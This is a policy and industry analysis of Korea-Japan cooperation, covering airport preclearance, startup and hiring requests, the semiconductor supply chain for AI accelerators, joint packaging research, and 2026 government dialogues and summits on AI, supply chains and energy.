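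**Startups.** Both countries already help startups enter the other's market. The chambers want them to also support joint pilot projects, in which a startup tests its product with a local company and then sells it there. In a 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean startup organisation, 26 of 44 Korean startups (59.1%) that were active in Japan or considering it said they needed relationships with local customers and companies, according to 서. The finding fits the request well, but the sample is small and leaves out Japanese startups that want to sell in Korea.

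### What preclearance would take

Preclearance would require the most legal work of the four requests. Today, when a Korean passenger flies from Gimpo to Haneda, Korean officers check her as she leaves, and a Japanese inspector decides at Haneda whether to admit her. With full preclearance, the Japanese inspector would decide this at Gimpo, and she would only have to collect her bags and pass customs at Haneda.

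Japan's immigration law is an obstacle to this. The Immigration Control and Refugee Recognition Act requires foreigners to apply for landing permission at the port where they want to enter, and most must give fingerprints and a photograph. Korea's Immigration Act also places the entry inspection at the port of entry. The Diet and the National Assembly would probably both have to amend these laws for a decision made abroad to count as final. The two justice ministries, which are responsible for immigration, would draft the changes.

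The governments would also need an agreement, which their foreign ministries would negotiate, because a state's officers cannot exercise official powers in another country without its consent. The agreement would have to settle whether a Japanese inspector at Gimpo may search or hold a traveller, which country's courts deal with an inspector who breaks the law, and what happens to people the inspector turns away, including anyone who asks for asylum. Because such terms affect domestic law, both parliaments would normally have to approve the agreement. Some Koreans may also dislike Japanese officials exercising state power on Korean soil, given Japan's past colonial rule.

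The remaining work is practical. Airport operators and transport ministries would have to find space for the inspectors and keep cleared passengers apart from others on arrival. Someone would have to pay for the officers' postings. If the governments also wanted to move customs and quarantine checks, they would need to involve the finance, health and agriculture authorities.

This can take years. Canada and the United States had decades of experience with preclearance when they signed a new agreement in March 2015, but it took effect only in August 2019, after both had passed legislation.

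A lighter version could come sooner. Inspectors abroad could check documents in advance and leave the formal decision to a quick step on arrival. This would require fewer changes to the law. Korea and Japan briefly used a form of advance check around the 2002 football World Cup, which they co-hosted.

### How far the requests reach AI

During the campaign, Chey and other business leaders raised several bigger ideas than the ones that ended up in the joint proposal.

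| Subject | Idea raised in the summer of 2026 | Request of 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | A pilot for travel without passports | Permanent immigration lanes; study of preclearance |
| Jobs | Recognition of careers and qualifications across the border | Internships, recruitment fairs and regional job events |
| Startups | More investment between the two countries' startups | Joint pilots and sales with local companies |
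| AI | Sharing of AI data; more cooperation on AI and semiconductors | No separate request |

AI is the only subject in the table that disappeared altogether. The chambers may have wanted results that people would notice quickly. 서 describes the aim as more cooperation that tourists and business people can feel. Lawmakers can also press a justice ministry about airport queues more easily than they can create a joint chip project, which depends on companies such as SK and on government budgets.

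The startup request comes closest to AI. Joint pilots suit many AI products. A system that finds faults in car parts, for example, needs images from the customer's factory and corrections from its staff before it works well. A Korean AI company could therefore benefit as much as any other startup. But the factory's data may be confidential, and sending it abroad can raise legal problems. The large-business federations asked for common data rules in October, while the chambers' four requests do not include them. The federations also hope to revive a Korea-Japan startup forum in 2027, which could give AI companies another way to reach Japanese customers and investors.

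The hiring request could bring some Korean AI engineers to Japan. This would not necessarily require a change in the law, since Japan already accepts certain Korean state examinations in information processing in place of a degree for a work visa. However, the request only covers recruitment from Korean universities by Japanese employers, and Korean AI and chip companies such as SK hynix compete for the same graduates. An internship in Tokyo would clearly benefit a student who cannot find work in Seoul. But AI engineers are in demand in both countries, so the scheme could just move scarce staff from Korea to Japan unless they later return or work on joint projects.

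## What could cooperation on AI and semiconductors consist of?

Korean and Japanese chip companies already supply each other, so cooperation is easier in semiconductors than in AI models. Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. They buy many of the materials and machines they need to make it from Japan. The clearest joint work under way is research on packaging, which combines the processor and memory in one product. Ideas for shared computing power, data and AI models are less advanced, partly because each country wants its own AI.

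### One accelerator, step by step

Nvidia designs its Rubin AI accelerator in the United States. It is built for the huge numbers of parallel calculations that AI models require. Each Rubin combines two large processor chips with eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM in volume production. A typical stack holds 12 memory chips, so one accelerator contains 96.

All these chips are made on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. HBM uses polished wafers, while advanced processors use wafers with an extra layer of crystal on top, according to the industry association SEMI (2026). Japan's Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO lead the market for 300 mm wafers with shares of 27% and 24%. Taiwan's GlobalWafers has 17% and Korea's SK Siltron has 9%. These shares come from an equity note on autolab.pages.dev, a weak source, but they are compatible with 张's *AI算力狂飙催生百亿需求，半导体硅片涨价拐点确认*,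 which ranks a Chinese producer sixth in the world with about 6.8%.

Wafers are a small expense for chipmakers, who spent $11.4 billion on them in 2025, but adding capacity takes 18 to 24 months. SUMCO expects AI to need a million advanced wafers a month in 2026, more than a tenth of world demand for the 300 mm size. Total wafer shipments in the third quarter were 13.4% higher than a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026).

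Korea's own supplier, SK Siltron, is growing too. It planned to open a new plant in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *SK Siltron to bring new 300mm wafer capacity online*). The industrial group Doosan then agreed to buy a controlling stake in the company for 2.3 trillion won (Hsiao, 2026, *Doosan's SK Siltron acquisition reshapes semiconductor supply chain, accelerates AI-focused portfolio shift*). But if the 9% share is roughly right, SK Siltron could not replace the Japanese producers for years.

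Next, the chipmaker coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, then shines light on it through a patterned mask and washes part of the coating away. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo is the largest maker of photoresist and shares the lead in the EUV type with JSR, another Japanese company, according to FACTA's *シェアトップ／快進撃続く「東京応化工業」揺さぶるJSRの「MOR」* (2026). The headline *世界シェア25％！ 東京応化工業が半導体｢EUVフォトレジスト｣で独走する理由* (田宮, 2025) gives Tokyo Ohka 25% of the world market, probably for photoresists of all types.

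Korea's Dongjin Semichem also makes photoresist, but Samsung Electronics and SK hynix still depend on Japan for much of the most advanced kind. Japan tightened export controls on it and other materials in 2019. Chen (2026) reported in *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan* that Chinese suppliers are investing heavily to end Japan's dominance in chip materials, a market worth $73.2 billion. They cannot yet replace Japanese suppliers of photoresist for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, because China has no domestic supply of it, according to 中财网's *三井并购JSR加速光刻胶供应链重构 国产替代逻辑升维* (2026). Mitsui Chemicals' planned purchase of JSR, for 1.84 trillion yen according to the same article, would keep JSR under Japanese ownership.

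Korea and Japan both make chipmaking machines, but neither could run an advanced chip plant without Dutch and American ones. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes EUV lithography machines. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of the machines that apply and develop photoresist, and it competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States in equipment that deposits and etches thin layers. Korean companies such as Wonik IPS and Jusung Engineering also make some of this equipment.

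Both countries also depend on Taiwan, where TSMC makes Rubin's processor chips. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking (making chips that other companies design) and Samsung had 5.9%, according to TrendForce figures in 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 日 패키징 R&D 거점 문 열어…TSMC도 택한 '소부장 강국'*.

### Korea's lead in memory

An HBM stack consists of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer thins the DRAM chips, connects them through vertical copper-filled holes, and stacks and bonds them. A base chip at the bottom communicates with the processor. Samsung makes its own base chip, but SK hynix has TSMC make the one for its HBM4, so even Korea's strongest product depends partly on Taiwan.

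The Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung earned 50% and 33% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Micron of the United States earned 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026).

Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Bernstein inferred these figures from exports by the Korean regions where the companies produce or package HBM, so late shipments can distort the estimate for a single quarter. Exports from SK hynix's regions, for example, nearly doubled in September.

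Technical problems at SK hynix are another reason to expect the gap to close. According to TrendForce, the company had trouble aligning data signals in HBM4, which delayed customers' approval. UBS forecasts that in 2027 Samsung will have 41% of HBM shipments and SK hynix 39%, measured by storage capacity.

HBM accounts for less of the current memory boom than people might expect. SK hynix's total revenue passed 100 trillion won (about $75 billion) in the third quarter, with an operating margin of 80%, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026). If Bernstein is right, only about a tenth of that revenue came from HBM. Much of the rest came from other DRAM, whose price has risen as American cloud companies order more for their servers. Samsung and SK hynix together had 66.5% of all DRAM revenue that quarter, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026).

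Japan has no large DRAM company of its own. Its last one, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the following year. Micron still makes DRAM at Elpida's former plant in Hiroshima, and the Japanese government subsidises its investment there. Japan therefore has a domestically made alternative to Korean memory, though an American company decides who gets it.

### Packaging and testing

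To assemble a Rubin, TSMC puts the processor chips and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. The interposer sits on a larger board, the package substrate.

Japanese suppliers are especially strong in this step. Ibiden makes high-performance substrates, and Ajinomoto supplies nearly all of the insulating film in such substrates. Namics makes underfill, the protective material between chip and substrate. Disco makes machines that grind wafers thin and cut them into chips. Korea's main strength in packaging equipment is Hanmi Semiconductor, whose machines bond the memory chips in an HBM stack.

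Some Japanese suppliers' market positions are weakening. Taiwan's Eternal Materials has probably overtaken Japan's Resonac in dry-film resist, a solid version of photoresist that suits very large packages, according to FACTA's *台湾・長興が逆転／レゾナックがAI半導体材料で首位陥落か* (2026). Packages for AI chips are getting bigger, and manufacturers plan to make them on panels at least 60 cm square instead of 30 cm wafers. Suppliers that win customers during this change could keep them for years.

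Companies test the chips several times during production, because one faulty memory stack can ruin an expensive package. Japan's Advantest has more than half of the market for chip testers, and its main rival is Teradyne of the United States.

Korea depends on Japan mostly for materials and equipment for its factories, while Japan depends on Korea for a finished component. An interruption in supply would hurt Korea sooner, because a memory plant has to stop when it runs out of photoresist, whereas a Japanese data centre that can't get new HBM can keep running but can't expand.

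Japan also gets much of its HBM indirectly, inside accelerators that Nvidia sells and TSMC assembles. A Korean promise to give Japan priority would have little effect unless both companies agreed to it. But Japanese producers sell photoresist directly to Samsung and SK hynix, so the two governments could agree on early warnings of shortages, or on keeping larger stocks in Korea, without involving anyone else.

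### What companies already do together

On 8 September 2026 Samsung opened its Advanced Package Lab in Yokohama, which develops packaging for AI chips. Samsung is spending 40 billion yen (about $254 million) on it over five years from 2024, and the Japanese government will pay up to half. Its clean room is much like a production line. The lab has 95 Korean and Japanese researchers, and Samsung plans to have more than 100 by the end of 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 日 요코하마에 첨단 패키징 R&D 거점*.

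The lab works with about 50 Japanese companies. When one of them develops a new material, Samsung can test it and build a prototype in Yokohama. Previously, Samsung had to ship the material to Korea, which required chemical approvals and customs procedures, and an evaluation could take two months. The lab will shorten the evaluation time, though 권 does not say by how much.

The Japanese government's support plan includes research on "3.xD" packaging, which combines side-by-side chips with stacked ones. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung taps Japan for 3.xD chiplet push as packaging race heats up* that Samsung is developing large packages of this kind for AI processors. Samsung also wants to be closer to Japanese suppliers of HBM materials and equipment as it tries to catch up with SK hynix, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung turns to Japan for packaging edge*. The company plans to extend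 the research to wafer bonding and glass substrates, according to Nam (2026) in *Samsung chairman highlights chip packaging, visits Japanese unit*.

This is real cooperation, but Samsung owns the lab and sets its direction. Japanese suppliers also work with TSMC, which opened a similar centre in Tsukuba in 2022 and develops substrates, underfill and bonding equipment there with Japanese companies and universities. A material that a supplier improves with Samsung's help may end up in TSMC's packages too, unless the supplier's contract with Samsung forbids it.

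Cooperation also takes place in Korea. Tokyo Ohka makes photoresist in Incheon, and from 2016 SK set up joint ventures with Japanese chemical companies to make etching gas and thin-film materials in Korea. Tokyo Electron is among the equipment makers with a base or an investment in Yongin, south of Seoul, where Samsung and SK hynix are building new plants. The 92 suppliers of materials, parts and equipment that have moved there or plan to are investing about 3.4 trillion won.

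The table separates what companies have built or signed from what they have only announced or discussed.

| Project | Companies | Commitment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Package Lab, Yokohama | Samsung and about 50 Japanese partners | 40 billion yen over five years, up to half from Japan's government | Open since September 2026 |
| Japanese AI processor made by Samsung | Samsung and Preferred Networks | An order for 2-nanometre chips and their packaging | Announced as an order in July 2024 |
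| Memory for the Stargate data centres | Samsung, SK and OpenAI; SoftBank helps to finance Stargate | Letters of intent | Signed in October 2025; not purchase contracts |
| Korea-Japan strategic platform | Chey Institute and *Yomiuri Shimbun* | A website and a search for joint projects | Launched in November 2026 |
| SK hynix production in Japan | SK hynix | None | Under consideration |

The last possibility is an SK factory in Japan. Chey Tae-won raised it on 31 August 2026, the day of the chambers' meeting in Sendai, when he said that SK was looking across Japan and could consider places with enough electricity and water. The press speculated about a plant in Miyagi, the prefecture around Sendai, but SK hynix and the prefecture said that nothing had been decided. A factory would tie the two countries together far more than a laboratory does, but it would also move jobs and tax revenue that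 Korea probably wants to keep to Japan.

The platform is at an even earlier stage and has yet to produce a project. Chey and Toshikazu Yamaguchi, president of the *Yomiuri Shimbun* group, lead it together and want it to connect existing cooperation bodies, according to *최태원 SK그룹 회장, 日 요미우리신문과 손잡고 민간 한일협력 플랫폼 출범* (전, 2026). It may help companies find partners.

Joint work on AI models and robots is on a smaller scale. In 2025 the Korean startup Upstage and Japan's Karakuri released Syn, a Japanese-language model they developed jointly. Naver, Korea's largest internet company, and SoftBank combined the messaging service Line with Yahoo Japan in 2021 under a holding company they owned equally. In the same year Hyundai Motor Group bought control of the American robot maker Boston Dynamics from SoftBank, which kept a minority stake. Of these, only Syn was a joint AI project, and it needed just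 two companies and a market.

Korean companies' biggest AI deals are with other partners. In July 2026, when President Lee Jae-myung met the heads of Nvidia, Broadcom and OpenAI in San Francisco, Korean companies agreed on partnerships worth $950 billion with global technology companies (Yi, 2026, *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*). That is more than 3,000 times the budget of the Yokohama lab, though the comparison exaggerates the difference because the $950 billion probably includes many years of expected sales and investment. Still, the deals show where Korean companies expect to earn their money, and cooperation with Japan will mainly help them serve those customers.

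### Joint research and standards

Packaging is the obvious subject for the joint research that business leaders discussed in Sendai. Samsung and SK hynix know what the next generation of memory will require, and Japanese companies make many of the materials it will need.

Deciding who owns the results would be the difficult part. A Japanese chemical company wants to sell a new material to every chipmaker, while the Korean company that helped to develop it wants to use it before its competitors can. The partners could settle this by giving the Korean company exclusive supply for a short period. If Samsung and SK hynix both took part, the partners would also need to keep each company's plans from the other.

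Public money raises a second problem, because each ministry would have to accept that some of the benefit goes abroad. Japan subsidises the Yokohama lab because it is in Japan. In a joint programme, Korean taxpayers might pay for researchers in Yokohama, or Japanese taxpayers for a test line in Yongin. The two countries could avoid this by each paying for its own participants, as many international research programmes do. This arrangement would suit the smaller companies and research institutes that some participants in Sendai wanted to include, since they can't afford a laboratory like Samsung's.

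Shared standards, which Chey wants for care robots and medical AI, would cost less. A joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, writes most international AI standards, and each country has one vote on it. Korea and Japan could agree on proposals beforehand so that each proposal starts with two votes. Korea and Japan already meet China in a regular forum on standards in Northeast Asia.

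A standard is useful only if it settles something that companies would otherwise do differently. The size of the large panels for AI packages is a good candidate, because a supplier has to design its machines for a particular size and takes a risk if Samsung, TSMC and others choose different ones. In medical AI, the two countries could agree on how to test a system that reads scans, so that a company would not have to repeat the whole test in the other country. Their health regulators would have to accept each other's results, which companies can't arrange by themselves.

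### Shared computing, data and models

Pooled computing power would let researchers and startups in one country use accelerators in the other. Chey proposed closer cooperation on AI and energy when he spoke in Tokyo in June 2026, and a shared data centre would involve both fields.

To pool computing power, the two countries would have to give each other time on separate systems or build a new one together at a single site. They could not simply join their data centres into one large machine. Training a large model requires thousands of accelerators to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, and they work best in the same place. Seoul and Tokyo are more than 1,100 km apart, so a signal takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel one way through optical fibre, far longer than between neighbouring machines.

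The European Union does both through EuroHPC, a joint body that buys supercomputers with its member states and gives their researchers time on them. Korea and Japan would need a similar agreement on who pays, who gets time and whose law applies to the data. They would also need electricity, which is probably harder to get, since a large AI data centre can use as much as a city. Exchanging computing time between two existing public centres would be a much easier start, and could show whether researchers want the service before anyone pays for a new building.

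The AI data that Chey wants the two countries to share could be text or industrial records. The gain from pooling general text would probably be modest, because a company that wants a good Japanese model mostly needs good Japanese text. Korean and Japanese have similar grammar and many words of Chinese origin, so a model trained on one may learn the other somewhat faster, but the two languages use different scripts.

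Sharing industrial data looks more promising. Factories in both countries make cars, ships and electronics, and AI systems for robots need recordings of real work that developers can't collect from the internet. Companies guard such data closely, so a shared collection would need rules on who may use it and what happens to a model trained on a company's data if that company later withdraws. Copyright law would also matter, because Japan has explicitly allowed developers to copy protected works for machine learning since 2019, while Korea has long relied on a general fair-use rule.

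Korean and Japanese developers could go further and build a model together, either from scratch or by adapting an open model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Japan's National Institute of Informatics already publishes open Japanese models, so a Korean team can build on its work without an agreement between governments. A joint test of how well models handle Korean and Japanese would be cheaper still, and it would help buyers in both countries even if the developers kept competing.

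### Joint purchasing

Korea and Japan could jointly buy goods that they both import. Chey has argued for buying energy together. President Lee's October call for closer economic ties also covered supply chains, according to The Korea Herald, but did not commit Korea to a common buyer. For chips, the two countries could buy critical minerals and specialised gases such as helium together. A joint buyer could demand lower prices or hold a common reserve. It would need approval from competition authorities, because companies that normally compete would be agreeing on what to pay. It would also need a rule for sharing shipments in a crisis.

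Memory is a poor candidate for cooperation because Korea sells it and Japan buys it. TrendForce expects DRAM prices, including HBM, to rise by another 15% to 20% in the last quarter of 2026, which would help Samsung and SK hynix but hurt Japanese makers of computers and game consoles. Long-term contracts with a price ceiling now cover about half of the volume customers buy. Japanese companies might benefit more from such contracts than from any purchasing scheme, but SK hynix has little reason to offer them a discount while it can sell everything it makes.

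If Korea and Japan bought accelerators jointly, they would be a somewhat larger customer, but probably not large enough to change the price. Nvidia decides how many it sells to each buyer, and cloud companies in the United States order far more than Korean or Japanese buyers do.

### Where the partners compete

The Japanese government is funding Rapidus, a competitor to Samsung in contract chipmaking. Japanese companies including Toyota and Sony founded Rapidus in 2022. It is developing 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido with IBM technology and plans to start volume production in 2027. Samsung already makes chips of this generation and needs more customers for them. Preferred Networks, the Japanese company that ordered its AI processor from Samsung, also reached an outline agreement with Rapidus in January 2025. Japan is also subsidising TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, so it is supporting manufacturing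 by Samsung's rivals while it supports Samsung's packaging research.

The overlap doesn't rule out cooperation. Samsung has a small share of the market, so it has more to gain from winning customers from TSMC than from keeping Rapidus small. Rapidus will need HBM to package complete AI accelerators, and the likely suppliers are Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. Japanese equipment makers sell to all of them and would lose orders if either country tried to make its chip industry self-sufficient.

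Korea buys chipmaking materials from Japan but wants to buy less. Every Korean company that learns to make an advanced photoresist takes business from a Japanese one. Joint production in Korea is a compromise that already works. The Japanese company keeps the sale and its know-how, and the Korean chipmaker gets a source closer to its factory. This does not end Korea's dependence on Japan, because the raw ingredients may still come from there.

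The rivalry over AI models is more political. Both governments want "sovereign AI", meaning systems that their own country can build and control. Korea's government wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers. Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the presidential council on AI strategy, discussed this aim with the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea on 25 November 2026 (Lee 2026, *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation*). In 2025 the Korean government chose five teams from the country to compete in building national models. Japan has supported its own developers with computing power since 2024.

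A shared model would be cheaper than two national ones, but neither country would fully control it. Each government would want to be sure it could still run and update the model if relations deteriorated. Giving both a complete copy would partly solve this problem, but they would still have to agree on who may sell services based on the model and who pays for the next version.

Korean and Japanese developers that want to sell to each other's governments will have to compete with companies from other countries. Cohere of Canada, for example, has been meeting senior officials in Korea, Japan and Singapore to promote sovereign AI built with local partners, according to 장 (2026), in *코히어 CEO, 韓·日·싱가포르 정부 고위층 잇단 접촉…亞 소버린 AI 공략 가속*. A Canadian supplier may be politically easier for a Japanese ministry to choose than a Korean one, and easier for a Korean ministry to choose than a Japanese one.

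The companies' strengths in robotics are closer to their strengths in chips. Japan's Fanuc and Yaskawa are among the largest makers of industrial robots, and Japanese suppliers dominate the market for precision gears in robot joints. Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics and has large car factories where it can use its robots. SoftBank, which sold Hyundai control of Boston Dynamics, became a more direct competitor when it agreed in October 2025 to buy the robot business of the Swiss group ABB. Korean robot makers will probably keep buying Japanese gears while competing with Japanese companies to sell finished robots.

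## What are the two governments already doing together?

Korean and Japanese officials met at least ten times in the year before the lawmakers' resolution to discuss AI, advanced technology or supply chains. They agreed on an emergency procedure for supply disruptions and on steps to help each other with oil and gas. Their agreements on AI are mostly to hold further talks. The two countries have separate AI laws, so a company that works in both has binding duties in Korea and mainly voluntary guidelines in Japan.

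### The economic security dialogue

The economic security dialogue is the official forum that deals most directly with both AI and chips. The two countries set it up in 2023 and held the fifth round in Tokyo on 1 September 2026. Kim Sung-yeol, the Korean president's secretary for economic security, and Takeshi Soda, a Cabinet councillor at Japan's National Security Secretariat, led the delegations, according to Ji (2026), in *Korea, Japan discuss chip, AI cooperation in economic security dialogue*.

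Kim works in the president's office, and Soda's secretariat coordinates security policy for the prime minister, so both can bring ministries together. This is useful for semiconductors, because one ministry may be paying for a joint laboratory while another worries that the technology will leak abroad. But neither man is a minister, and neither can change an export rule or approve a subsidy.

The delegations explained their policies to each other. They then discussed how to develop and protect advanced technologies such as AI and semiconductors, and how to stabilise supplies of energy and critical minerals, The Korea Times reported, citing a statement by Korea's presidential office. Protecting technology usually means export controls, checks on foreign investors and rules against leaks of trade secrets. A joint project needs exemptions from some of these, or at least quick approvals, so it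 makes sense to discuss development and protection together.

The only result the presidential office announced was that the next round would take place in 2027. This is weak evidence that the officials achieved nothing, since they may exchange unpublished warnings about a supplier or a suspected leak. But no chip or AI project is publicly known to have come out of the dialogue.

The dialogue, which began under President Yoon Suk-yeol and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, has at least continued under President Lee Jae-myung and two more Japanese prime ministers. Chey Tae-won asked the lawmakers for something that would keep cooperation going through political changes. The governments had already kept this dialogue going for three years, though relations were good during that time.

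### Supply chains and energy

The governments have gone furthest on supply chains. On 14 March 2026 their industry ministers, Ryosei Akazawa of Japan and Kim Jung-kwan of Korea, signed a partnership arrangement that gives each side a procedure to follow when supplies run short. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published the main points in a fact sheet, *Japan–Republic of Korea Supply Chain Partnership Arrangement* (2026).

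If an accident closed a Japanese plant that makes photoresist for Korean chipmakers, Japan would notify Korea of the likely shortage where necessary. Korea could then ask for an emergency meeting, which the two ministries would have to hold within five days unless they had a valid reason for delay. At the meeting they could put Korean buyers in touch with other suppliers and share experience from earlier disruptions. The fact sheet does not oblige Japan to set aside stocks for Korea or to favour Korean customers.

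The arrangement also covers shortages that a government causes itself. Both ministries will try to minimise unnecessary trade restrictions that affect supply chains, and either can request consultations on a restriction and comment on it. If Japan tightened its controls on chip materials again, as it did in 2019, Korea would have a recognised way to object but could not veto the controls.

The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea and Japan Launch Industrial and Trade Policy Dialogue* describes a stronger commitment on this part, reporting that the two countries agreed to refrain from measures that could harm each other's supply chains and to consult in advance if such measures became necessary. METI's fact sheet includes only a promise to try, and it does not specify that consultations must come before a restriction takes effect. This difference matters to a Korean chipmaker because a few weeks'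 warning would give it time to build up stocks.

METI calls the two ministries "participants" rather than "parties", which suggests that the arrangement is not legally binding. Governments usually choose "participants" when they don't want to create obligations under international law. The arrangement still has more practical content than the lawmakers' resolution because it assigns tasks to two ministries and sets a deadline in days.

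The fact sheet's sections on particular sectors cover critical minerals, other resources and liquefied natural gas (LNG). It does not mention semiconductors or AI, although the emergency procedure is general enough to cover chip materials. The ministries may jointly seek new mineral sources and investments, and they will cooperate on cleaner mining and less wasteful refining. They already had a separate dialogue on critical minerals. At its second session, in Seoul in December 2025, officials discussed the copper refining market, according to METI's *Second Japan-Korea High Level Dialogue in the Field of Critical Minerals Held* (2025).

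Energy security became more urgent in 2026 because of the crisis in the Middle East. On 19 May the two industry ministries set out further steps in a *Joint Press Release on the Enhancement of Cooperation on Energy Security* (METI, 2026). The ministries will encourage companies to plan for emergency swaps of crude oil and petroleum products, and for joint work on buying and shipping oil. Each country would also avoid unnecessary export restrictions on these products.

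For LNG, the two governments want to build on a memorandum that Japan's largest power producer, JERA, and the state-controlled Korea Gas Corporation signed in March. Japan and Korea are the world's second- and third-largest LNG importers. In an LNG swap, one company takes a cargo meant for the other and returns the same amount later, so a country short of gas gets it sooner. Both countries generate much of their electricity from gas, and chip plants and data centres need a steady supply. Energy cooperation may therefore do more for AI in the short term than the official talks on AI, though this connection does not appear in the press release.

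The ministries also planned a regular Industry and Trade Policy Dialogue between senior officials. Its subjects include economic security, supply chains, steel and minerals, according to The Asia Business Daily. AI and chips are not on that list, but officials could easily discuss them in a forum on industrial policy.

### The summits of 2026

Lee and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi held three summits between January and November 2026. They discussed supply chains at all three. AI came up less regularly, and the two governments did not always describe it in the same way.

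Lee visited Nara, Takaichi's hometown, on 13 January. The leaders discussed supply chains in depth and agreed that their ministries should talk more about economic security, according to the official Japanese account, *Japan-ROK Summit Meeting (Summary)* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2026). The summary has no item on AI, and Takaichi did not mention AI in her opening statement to the press, *Prime Minister Takaichi's Remarks at the Joint Press Occasion with President Lee* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2026).

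An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) reported that the leaders told a joint news conference they had agreed to cooperate on AI. Reuters listed AI among the subjects they discussed, in a story that ThePrint published as *Japan, South Korea push for closer ties to counter regional tension* (2026). Takaichi's published statement doesn't mention AI, so the agencies probably relied on Lee's.

Takaichi visited Andong, Lee's hometown, on 19 May. This time she spoke about AI, calling it both a challenge and an opportunity in a speech her office published as *Visit to the Republic of Korea (2)* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2026). She said the relevant authorities would continue to discuss AI and economic security, with the aim of cooperation that benefits both countries. The office's ten-point summary of her meeting with Lee, also titled *Japan-ROK Summit Meeting (Summary)*, again omits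 AI but covers supply chains and energy in some detail.

Lee was more enthusiastic in his *Joint Press Statement by President Lee Jae Myung* (South Korea's presidential office, 2026), presenting AI as a field where the two countries could combine their strengths. He hoped that their companies and people would lead the way to a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", which appears to be his name for a society where everyone shares in the benefits of AI. But he said only that he had emphasised this, whereas he described cooperation on LNG and crude oil as agreed.

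Lee said he and Takaichi agreed on the need to discuss how the two countries could cooperate in protecting personal data in the age of AI. Such cooperation could matter to companies that want to train AI systems on Korean and Japanese data. The leaders also talked about space exploration and health technology.

The third summit took place in Manila on 17 November, on the sidelines of a meeting of Southeast Asian leaders. It came two days before the leaders of the United States, China and Russia were due to hold their first three-way summit, and commentators in Korea feared that the three might discuss the Korean peninsula without Korea. Lee and Takaichi agreed that close communication between their governments was important, as 성 (2026) reported in *李·다카이치, 미·중·러 회담 앞두고 "한일 전략적 소통 중요" [아세안+3 정상회의]*. They also promised more cooperation on supply chains and energy security.

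The Korean government's account of the Manila summit does not mention AI, according to 日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site that summarised it. Lee praised the growing exchanges between the two countries' governments, parliaments and private sectors. He wanted cooperation whose results ordinary people could feel, and said the two countries also needed to make progress on difficult issues. The chambers of commerce made a similar argument for their four requests when they met the lawmakers 13 days later.

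Lee is due to visit Japan again in January 2027. At their Manila summit, he thanked Takaichi for the invitation and said he would come, as The Korea Herald reported in *Lee, Takaichi hold summit amid record goodwill* (2026). The governments had not announced a date, place or agenda by then. Takaichi had suggested in May that she might take him to a hot spring.

The visit could give officials a reason to prepare something on AI. When senior diplomats met in March, after the Nara summit, to discuss economic security and emerging technology, they cited the leaders' agreement, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The 17th Japan-ROK High-Level Economic Consultations* (2026). The industry ministries published their energy plans on the day of the Andong summit. Officials use summits as deadlines, but so far mainly for energy and supplies.

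### Official talks on AI

The separate AI talks grew out of a September 2025 summit in Busan, where Lee and Shigeru Ishiba, Takaichi's predecessor, agreed to revive a joint committee on science and technology. The committee dates from a 1985 agreement but had not met since 2009. When it met again in Tokyo in November 2025, its subjects included AI, space, quantum technology and biotechnology, according to 春夏冬.

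Diplomats then held the first round of AI talks in Tokyo on 5 February 2026. Shin Dong-min, who directs the Korean foreign ministry's AI diplomacy division, met Akira Kadomoto, a director for economic diplomacy at the Japanese ministry. According to *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries' AI Working Level Meeting Held* (2026), by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they compared national policies and discussed working together in the United Nations, the G20 and other bodies. They also discussed practical cooperation, for which the ministry named only one example, physical AI.

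The second round, in Seoul on 21 October, brought in officials who know the industry. Japan sent people from the Cabinet Office and its communications, industry and science ministries. Korea sent officials from its science, industry and culture ministries and from the presidential committee on AI strategy. These bodies fund research and write rules for companies, so they could turn a general agreement into a project. Korea may have included the culture ministry to discuss copyright, but the Japanese announcement did not record what each ministry said.

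The announcement also listed cooperation with third countries, including poorer ones, among the subjects. This could mean offering AI training or joint projects in Southeast Asia, where both countries want to sell technology. The officials did not announce a project, a joint text or a date for the next round.

Japan still holds its AI talks with Korea at the level of division directors, but it holds higher-level talks with some other countries. A senior deputy foreign minister led the first Japan-France dialogue on AI in Paris in June 2026, and companies from both countries joined part of it, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026). Japan and France had issued a joint statement on AI safety and other subjects that April. Japan and India launched an AI cooperation initiative in 2025 and began a strategic dialogue the next year.

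Directors may settle details that deputy ministers leave open, but they usually can't commit another ministry's budget. If union members want higher-level talks, the French format is an obvious model, especially because it includes companies in the meeting.

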